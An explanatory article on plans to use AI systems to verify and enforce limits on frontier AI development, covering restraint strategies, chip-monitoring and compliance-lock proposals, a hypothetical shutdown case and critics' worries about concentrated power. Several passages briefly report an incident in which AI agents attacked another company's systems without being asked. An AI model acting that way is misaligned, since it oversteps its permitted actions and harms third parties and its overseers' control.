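# Using AI to enforce limits on AI development: the risk of concentrated power

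## Limits on AI development and the power to enforce them

Several plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe would limit how fast or how far companies and governments may develop it. Some would also use AI systems to find and stop projects that break the limit. Whoever runs those systems gains a means of surveillance and coercion, and people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether enforcing the limits justifies giving someone that power.

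Suppose a group of states bans the training of AI models above a certain level of ability, and a company trains one anyway, in an unmarked building, on chips bought through intermediaries. The enforcing states could use an AI system to search electricity records, shipping documents and intercepted messages until it located the building, then break into the company's network and shut the machines down. That would enforce the ban, but with very little change to the system, the same states could also use it to find and shut down an opposition newspaper's servers.

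The ban in this example is a form of capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. The usual reason for it is fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule, and enforcement means making the party comply by penalizing it, denying it resources or disabling its project. Enforcement AI means AI systems that detect, judge or stop breaches of limits on AI development. Many proposed limits apply to compute, the computing work used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

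Power concentration means that a state, a company or a small group gains power that others can no longer check. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours worries about a more severe case, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government might be only a step towards that.

AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems that would otherwise need skilled people, makes this worry more serious. Large projects have always needed large workforces, and 80,000 Hours points out that leaders have had to convince those workers that the work was good or at least acceptable. Its example is the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak. A surveillance agency with human staff faces the same constraint, because its analysts can leak information and its officers can refuse orders. If AI systems do the watching and the disabling,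 the people in charge need far fewer people to cooperate.

### Restraint by one actor and by many

How much enforcement a limit needs depends on who is restraining whom. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, sets out the main distinctions in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.) He argues for restraint because safety work takes time, and developers fail if they cannot make each generation of AI safe before they build the next, even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

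Carlsmith calls it individual restraint when an actor slows down on its own. A company that is ahead of its rivals can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it. Neither option requires much monitoring, because a company that limits only its own work doesn't need to inspect other companies or be able to stop them. At most, a company that burns a lead has to know roughly how large the lead is. But individual restraint doesn't slow anyone else down. The extra time for safety work lasts only until rivals catch up, and the companies that stay in the race still pose the risk that the cautious one hoped to avoid.

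Carlsmith uses "collective restraint" to mean several actors slowing down because of some interaction between them, or because an outside body makes them. A national regulator can hold back all the companies in its country, states can set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a strong state can impose limits on weaker ones. Each party gives something up on the understanding that the others do too, and one that secretly cheats may gain a great deal.

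Commentators often describe the resulting problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), used the phrase for American AI companies, none of which can afford to brake alone. Carlsmith thinks that the comparison can make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could each race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

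- If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order that follows.
- If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads.
- If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order lies somewhere between the two.

Given these numbers, it makes sense to race if a rival is racing. It can also make sense to hold back if the rival does, because a world order led by your own country may not be worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will hunt a hare instead if he expects the other to leave.

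Carlsmith puts no values on the outcomes, but adding some shows how much depends on monitoring. In this example, extinction is worth 0, a world order led by your own country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth 0.5 and the compromise is worth 0.75. The example also assumes that a country that races gets there first. Racing is then worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.675 if the rival also holds back (90% of 0.75), but only 0.2 if the rival races (40% of 0.5). Your country should therefore hold back only if it is more than about 63% sure that the rival is doing the same. If you dislike the rival's order more, and value it at 0.2 and the compromise at 0.6, the threshold rises to about 91%. Countries that fear each other more therefore need more confidence that the other is holding back, and verification is the obvious way to get it.

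Confidence is not enough to restrain a government that does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that such a government might race regardless and might not even want an agreement, so others would have to persuade, pay or force it. He also thinks the threat of cyber or physical attack may have to back cooperative agreements, in case a member expels the inspectors and resumes development. Members might deliberately build their approved data centres where they are easy to attack. For these reasons he attributes the pressure to centralise power mainly to collective restraint, and much less to a company slowing down by itself.

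### Stopping development and approving its next stage

A limit can also differ in what it allows. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping AI development and "green-lighting" for approving the next stage once it is safe enough. Some plans put nearly all their weight on the ability to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, argued that research should focus on humanity's ability to restrict dangerous AI, up to a halt on all frontier work. (Frontier AI is the most capable AI of its day.)

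Carlsmith doubts that a pure stop is the best design, although he allows that it could be worth having if the danger were extreme enough. He expects a decades-long ban to break down as governments change and more actors become able to build dangerous systems. Researchers would also need access to real AI systems to make use of the time. He prefers a regime in which developers have to meet a safety standard at every new level of capability before they can move on.

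An enforcer that approves training runs has to know more than one that only stops them. Both have to discover that a run is happening, but the approver also has to judge the developer's evidence that the resulting system will be safe, and that evidence may include the company's most valuable secrets. But a regime that only stops runs has no natural end, and whatever surveillance and force it needs must stay in place as long as the ban does.

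Within one country, a regulator can have the power to approve AI without having the power to use it. Carlsmith compares such a regulator to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any and leaves many manufacturers in business. He thinks these powers are much harder to keep separate between rival states, because no neutral third party can certify the AI. An American government would assume that secrets shown to an international panel with Chinese staff would reach Beijing. Possible workarounds include pooling everything in one shared project or letting one dominant state police the rest, but both give the same group the power to judge AI and to control it.

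### Requests and commitments in 2026

Most of this was theory until July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies appealed to the US government in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the United States to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026) and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signatories by then included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

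The open letter, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, briefly proposes building on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases". Monitoring releases would not reveal a secret project whose owners do not intend to release anything.

The US government could already use ordinary legal means to hold back some models. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Both companies operated openly, at locations known to officials.

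In September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed that every frontier company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, without waiting for its competitors.

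The evaluators would handle verification under the plan. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators could learn a great deal about a company that lets them in, but they could do nothing about an undisclosed laboratory. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the companies that agreed to the scheme have given less access than promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

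In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing is dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. His question applies to any limit, even a gentle one, because somebody has to decide what counts as too fast.

Amodei answered on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model's release, its internal use or even its training, as Diario TI explains in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety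 work. Amodei would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to a cap on compute. In Carlsmith's terms, this is collective restraint with green-lighting, within one country.

The waiting period would need closer monitoring than anything in the July letter, because a regulator would have to know what a company does with an unreleased model on its own machines. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on its own and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Choosing 14 days instead of 60 is roughly what one would expect from a company whose competitors have made no such promise.

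Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but others want one. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Both the bill and Amodei's outline were still proposals at the start of December.

Fewer arrangements exist between states. On 25 September, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September). The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline as a step towards cooperation. But each government chooses what to disclose through the hotline, and neither side can use it to look for a project that the other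 is hiding.

None of these measures relies on enforcement AI. The embedded evaluators are people, the hotline depends on what governments report, and Amodei's power to block a training run is not yet law. As of early December 2026, no government or international body was publicly known to be using AI to enforce a limit on AI development. Evidence about how such a regime would behave therefore has to come from the monitoring tools that engineers have built or proposed, experiments on AI systems, and the record of older inspection regimes.

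## How limits would be monitored and enforced, and what AI would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how one state could check whether another keeps to rules on large AI projects. The American think tank RAND published the study as a working paper, before formal peer review. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and machine learning.

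They use "prover" for the party that has to show it is following the rules, and "verifier" for the party that checks. The prover may be a company or a whole government. It starts by declaring, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it does with them, including the models, data and code involved. The verifier then has to answer four questions:

- Are the declared results genuine? A prover might claim that a model came from one training run when it really came from another.
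- Do the declared models, data and code meet the rules? A model might have to pass a safety evaluation, for example.
- Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres do?
- Does the prover have any large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared?

If all the answers are satisfactory, every large use of chips is declared and within the rules. But a prover that wants to cheat will do it where the checks are weakest. If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, it should expect to catch a careful cheat about 40% of the time.

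"Large" here means work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, though the right threshold depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Baker and colleagues track compute because AI chips are specialised and fill whole buildings. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space. Tracking either would mean looking into many more activities unrelated to AI.

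### Equipment that records what chips do

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. Using several would provide a backup if one failed. Three of the layers rely on equipment (security features in chips, taps on network cables and analog sensors), and the rest rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

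Security features inside the chips could record the most. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip record the code, data and models it works on, and sign the record with a secret key. The signed record, or workload certificate, could show that a particular model came from particular code and data. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. A verifier could use it to test a company's model without receiving a copy. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

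Several chip designers offer or plan versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current ones would hold up against a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also considers using security features to track where chips are, but gives this only a supporting role, partly because current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

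Network taps are separate devices that copy data as it travels between chips, or between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier compares the copies with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. This could show both that a declaration is accurate and that a known data centre is doing little else. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep a random sample. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the analysis of that sample as an unsolved problem. Taps that captured everything passing between chips would also require new hardware next to the chips.

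The sample may contain valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose analysing it in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both parties secure. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover supervises their use and controls what information leaves the room. Ideally, the verifier learns little more than whether the prover complied.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. The tap sends the verifier only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data changes but don't reveal its contents. The prover stores the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

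Random checks can catch cheating without examining every record. If a prover has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is. The tap should make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the cables, but it cannot prevent the work itself. It is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

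Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use and heat. One way to use them is to compare the time that chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum it achieves in practice)

Suppose that meters show 10,000 chips running for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the verifier assumes that good software achieves half of that. If the prover declares 1.26 × 10^25 operations, that work should have taken 7 million chip-hours, which leaves 3 million unaccounted for. The prover could have used them for a secret training run. But if its software achieves only 35% of the maximum, the declared work would have taken all 10 million chip-hours. Meter readings can therefore give good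 reason for suspicion without showing that anyone broke a rule.

Sensors can also distinguish one kind of work from another. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this with a probe clamped around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, an AI chip. The probe recorded the chip training and running 17 language models and doing 25 other kinds of work. Software then distinguished training from running a finished model, and from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy. The operator's software does not control the probe, but someone has to enter the building to attach it, and the authority would probably have to keep monitoring on site.

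In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a test of a different approach. Kimpson fitted his software only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different. He also recorded prohibited training, some of it disguised, and the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained it. The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, and the experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. These are good laboratory results, but nobody has shown that the method works across a data centre with a hostile owner.

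### People who know about a breach

A large AI project needs many people, and whistleblowers among them can report breaches that equipment misses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, probably not counting workers such as construction and maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls, where each could privately compare the employer's declarations with what they know. Every employee would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something.

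Unlike a whistleblower, a person being interviewed may reveal a breach by accident. A verifier could ask several employees about the same project and look for contradictions. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they would be so easy to abuse. Both interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon with little new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

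AI labour could weaken both, because fewer people will know what a project is doing if AI systems do most of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some people to stay involved, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training these AI systems to report violations, although the people in charge could remove that behaviour.

National intelligence agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacked computers, so they don't need the cooperation of the party being monitored. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests tracing the money that a secret project spends on chips and other equipment. It also suggests keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts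 who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking, to confirm that they are not working on a secret project.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that spying and satellite images are of limited use for learning what another state's computers are doing. They can show in broad terms what the state is investing in chips and power plants, but checking the computations themselves requires cooperation. Verifiers should therefore benefit most from intelligence when searching for hidden data centres, and from sensors and taps once they are inside a known one.

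Experts disagree about when the technical methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would install special-purpose checking equipment in data centres and build one data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports expert estimates for checks built into the hardware itself that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

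Some physical checks could begin sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, says in its *Summary* of their paper that inspectors could start counting chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, though they would still need permission to enter. A regime that started in the next year or two would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, informants and spies. These intrude more on people than a power meter does, so privacy would depend more on what the regime's staff were allowed to ask and collect than on technology.

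### Compliance locks

All the methods so far collect evidence, and somebody else has to decide what to do with it. Nuclear inspection is similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and mainly refers apparent violations to other states, usually through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues keep this division for most of their plan, but point out that compliance locks would both check compliance and enforce it.

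A compliance lock makes a chip or server refuse work that is not approved. In one version, which Baker and colleagues base on an earlier proposal called offline licensing, it would work like this:

1. The chip produces a signed record of the work it has done.
2. The verifier checks the record and returns a signed licence, which lasts for a limited period.
3. The chip confirms that the signature is genuine and continues working.
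4. If no new licence arrives before the old one runs out, the chip slows down so much that it is of little use.

A more ambitious version would have the device check the work and decide automatically, with no outside approval.

A lock is attractive because it works even on chips nobody can find. Every chip needs a licence to run, so the verifier can make a chip useless without knowing where it is. But a verifier with only a power meter has to persuade a government to intervene before a suspicious data centre stops, whereas a data centre with locked chips stops unless the verifier keeps approving it. The lock works equally well whatever the verifier's reason for withholding a licence, whether it has found a secret training run or is trying to win a trade dispute.

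Baker and colleagues therefore treat locks with caution and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. They also describe a weaker version in which the prover licenses its own chips and the verifier monitors every licence. The verifier couldn't switch off undeclared chips but would still learn about them, which keeps much of the locks' value for checking. This suggests that states could choose how much enforcement power to hand over when they adopt the technology.

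Locks are also far from ready. The hardware would have to resist tampering by a government that has the chip, and Baker and colleagues describe major unsolved problems with that. Locks would do nothing about chips already in use without them, so inspectors would have to find those chips by other means. Inspectors would also have to find the chip factories to make sure that new chips had locks.

Cloud companies could withhold compute without any special chips. Under a scheme in the UN brief, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for the notification before granting access. This could grow into a licensing system for developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it technically feasible and argues that checks on compute are well suited to enforcement because compute is "excludable", meaning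 that others can deny a developer access to it in a way they cannot with ideas or data. The scheme would have less effect on a government that owns its data centres.

### Watching, judging and stopping

Enforcement AI could do three jobs in such a regime. It could watch for breaches by collecting and sorting possible signs of them, judge a prover's declarations by comparing them with the evidence, and stop the work in question. Researchers have proposed AI or other automated systems for parts of all three jobs, but some of the uses that matter most for power concentration are still projections.

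| Job | What researchers have proposed | What is still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Software that recognises training from power use (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | AI that searches satellite images, payments and intercepted messages for hidden projects |
| Judging | AI auditors that examine declared models, data and code (Baker and colleagues) | AI that gives the final verdict on a breach, with no human review |
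| Stopping | Locked chips that check their own work automatically (Baker and colleagues) | AI that chooses whose licences to withhold, or breaks into a project's computers and disables them |

Existing monitoring software is narrow. Gargiulo and Kulp used a random forest, a statistical method that combines the results of many simple decision trees, and theirs can only label recordings of electric current. An AI system that can read millions of messages to find a secret data centre is much more general, so it would be easier to redirect to other uses.

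Baker and colleagues compare fixed programs, human auditors and AI auditors for judging compliance. A fixed program applies tests written in advance, so its designers have to foresee what to look for. Human auditors can follow up an odd result with a new test, but they also remember the secrets they come across. AI auditors could also invent new tests, and the operator can erase their memory afterwards. MIRI also expects that AI could classify the work chips are doing and run evaluations without leaking sensitive data. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to act as auditors.

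Verifiers may turn to automated judging anyway because of the amount of evidence. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held in a data centre with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each, the verifier would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Human inspectors could not look into them all, so software would have to dismiss nearly all of them. Even if people formally made every decision, they would see only the cases the software had picked.

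The published plans give AI the smallest role in stopping violations. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and cyber or physical attacks as possible responses to a serious violation, all of which governments would decide on. A government could use AI to prepare or carry out a cyber attack, if its AI were skilled enough. It could also automate the whole process from monitoring to enforcement, so that a suspicious reading led to a verdict and a cancelled licence within seconds. That would stop a dangerous training run quickly, but it would also remove the people who might notice a mistake or refuse an order.

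### From first signal to shutdown

In a hypothetical case, a treaty limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. A company has moved 8,000 of its 20,000 registered chips from a data centre to a disused paper mill, where it is training a model above the limit. It claims that all 20,000 are still at the data centre, being used to answer customers' questions. All the chips have compliance locks, and the verifier renews their licences every 30 days based on the company's declarations.

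The first signal comes from bank records, where the verifier's AI system finds that a small firm with no other business has bought transformers and industrial cooling equipment for the mill. With different instructions, the system could use the same records to list everyone who donates to an opposition party.

The purchases lead to the company, so inspectors visit its registered data centre. They choose ten chips at random from the register and ask to see them. Because 40% of the chips are gone, the chance that all ten are present is 0.6%. The company says the missing ones are away for repair. Anyone who holds such a register also knows who owns computing power and where it is. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use it to choose military targets, although they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

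The verifier next needs to know what is happening at the mill. Infrared satellite images show heat from the roof day and night, and the power company's records show a sharp rise in demand. The same kinds of images and records can also reveal a weapons factory or show which houses in a town are occupied.

The AI system then checks a list of people with the skills to train a frontier model. Phone records show that nine of them are near the mill every weekday. The same records would show who had met a journalist or gone to a protest. One of the nine confirms the project during a routine visit to the verifier's office. Baker and colleagues would restrict such conversations to agreed topics, because a channel for whistleblowers could otherwise be used to collect trade secrets.

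This is strong evidence, but the company could still have an innocent explanation. For uncertain cases, Baker and colleagues set out steps that are each more costly or intrusive than the last. The verifier first asks for an explanation, and the company replies that the mill produces special effects for films. The verifier then opens a focused investigation and attaches sensors to the mill's power cables, and the readings look like training. Next, it demands to see the code, which an AI auditor examines in a trusted cluster. The auditor finds that the code doesn't match anything the company has declared.

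The last two checks could expose much more than a breach. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the design of AI models, and traces of a model's internal activity to reconstruct users' text. An auditor that understands a company's code well enough to find a violation can also learn the methods that give the company its advantage. The trusted cluster protects those methods only as long as the prover actually controls what leaves the room.

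While the investigation continues, the verifier demands that the company switch off the mill's chips. Baker and colleagues reserve such precautionary pauses for extreme cases, because they can be very expensive. A pause comes before anyone has proved a violation, so a verifier that wanted to hurt a competitor could demand repeated pauses on weak evidence.

When the company refuses, the verifier stops renewing the licences for the 8,000 chips, and they become useless within 30 days. The verifier could just as easily have refused licences for the other 12,000, which really are used to answer customers' questions, or for the chips in a hospital or a government ministry. Daily licences would have ended the training run sooner, but every owner of these chips would always be within a day of a shutdown.

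If the mill had held older chips without locks, the verifier would have had to ask the local government to cut the power or seize the equipment. If that government had been protecting the project, other states could only have imposed sanctions or launched a physical or cyber attack, and the tools for a cyber attack might also work against other networks.

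## The view that enforcement is the greater danger

Some critics think that nobody should build a system like the one that found the paper mill. They believe that people who could find and disable AI projects anywhere would be more dangerous than most of the projects. Their argument has five steps:

1. A limit on AI development works only if someone can find hidden projects almost anywhere and stop the ones whose owners refuse to comply.
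2. Until now, surveillance and force on that scale have needed many willing people, and rulers have had to worry that some would refuse.
3. AI systems can take over most of this work, so the enforcer no longer needs many people's consent.
4. Governments tend to keep powers that they take in an emergency.
5. The enforcer's powers will therefore pass to successors whom the founders did not choose and whom few people are in a position to refuse. That threatens liberty even if the founders meant well.

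These steps show only that enforcement is dangerous. To show that it is the greater danger, a critic also has to argue that loss of control is unlikely, or that there is a safer way to prevent it.

AI adds to an old worry about state power by replacing people who could refuse orders. Suppose a minister wants the verifier's system to produce a list of the opposition's donors. If dozens of human analysts had to handle the order, one of them might refuse or leak it. A minister who expects that may never give the order, so the possibility of refusal restrains governments even when nobody refuses. An obedient AI system could produce the list overnight, and only the minister and a technician would need to know. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly expect AI to make top-down control easier by automating decisions, surveillance and enforcement.

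Human refusal was never a reliable protection, though, because people often obey terrible orders. Any enforcement regime that started soon would still depend on human inspectors and informants. Developers could train enforcement AI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the training would decide what it refused.

Drago and Laine support the claim about emergency powers by citing Robert Higgs, who argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* that modern governments gain powers in crises and do not give them up afterwards. Their own example is the Soviet Union, where the state grew stronger under Stalin, although Marxist theory had promised that a temporary dictatorship would give way to a stateless society. Governments tend to keep emergency powers, but not always. Compliance locks would add a technical reason to expect them to, because the chips would still need licences even if a parliament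 let the emergency law lapse.

### Howard's case against licensing

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator that might license their development.

Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while people inside the licensed companies still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulator fears, those insiders gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. Anyone who wants power then has a reason to steal a model, bribe someone who has one, or get a job where they can control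 one. Howard thinks the licensing board itself could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard also expects enforcement to reach into people's homes. Gamers own the same kind of chips companies use for training, and volunteers could link their computers over the internet to train a model together. He quotes Yo Shavit, who had studied monitoring features for chips, warning that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and support open models that anyone can study and use.

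Events have weakened one of Howard's main premises, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Testing is a kind of use, but it happens inside the developer's company before any customer has the product, so a law that covered only applications could easily have missed the attack. Howard's point about home computers has held up better, but it matters only if volunteers with ordinary internet connections can compete with data centres full of specialised chips.

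### Centralisation and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that limiting who can obtain powerful AI would lead to "increasingly draconian measures". They call such limits "nonproliferation" policies, and examples include export controls, licences and bans on models that anyone can download. The methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that wants to keep the number of developers small has to watch more and more people.

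Narayanan and Kapoor think that even successful restrictions would make society more fragile. If most software relies on the same few models, a single flaw exposes all of it, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction has few other defences. The same reasoning applies to compliance locks, because a thief who copied the key for signing licences could approve secret training runs on any locked chip.

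Their alternative is resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with harm and keep working. They would fund research on AI risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, and help defenders such as software developers to use AI. They expect these measures to help however AI turns out. They also favour open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They recommend these policies cautiously, because they admit that such policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

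So a lot depends on how likely loss of control is. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic failure of alignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail at minor tasks first, and its owners to shut it down and redesign it before anyone trusts it with major ones. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this expectation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and tightened its controls, but by then the agents had broken into another company's systems.

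Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, without relying on an estimate of the risk, that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But people who fear AI could reply that developers are exposing them to danger based on the equally controversial belief that the technology is safe enough.

### Critics of a slowdown in 2026

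When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, many critics objected that it would protect their own companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

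Some of these critics have a commercial interest, as do the companies they criticise. Their complaint is also about market power, and it would apply even to a freeze with no surveillance. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told NPR that he objected to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". A public law that exempted smaller developers would meet much of that objection, but someone would have to enforce it.

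Others accept a slower pace but worry about who would supervise it. The Indian Express reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed the appeal for more time but argued that companies should not decide alone how much risk society accepts.

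Other critics think limits would fail. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and that four more have acquired them since. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks treaties are part of the reason that only nine states have them. If limits on AI did fail, the case against building an enforcement system would be stronger, because people would face the system's dangers and gain little safety.

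None of these objections is about enforcement AI, which the slowdown proposals of 2026 did not include.

### Defensive technology

Drago and Laine take the danger from AI more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think AI could cause a catastrophe on its own or help terrorists cause one. But they would rather make the world harder to attack than put a few people in charge of AI. They want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities to test sewage for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite insecure software. They also want more research on alignment and on preventing misaligned AI from doing damage.

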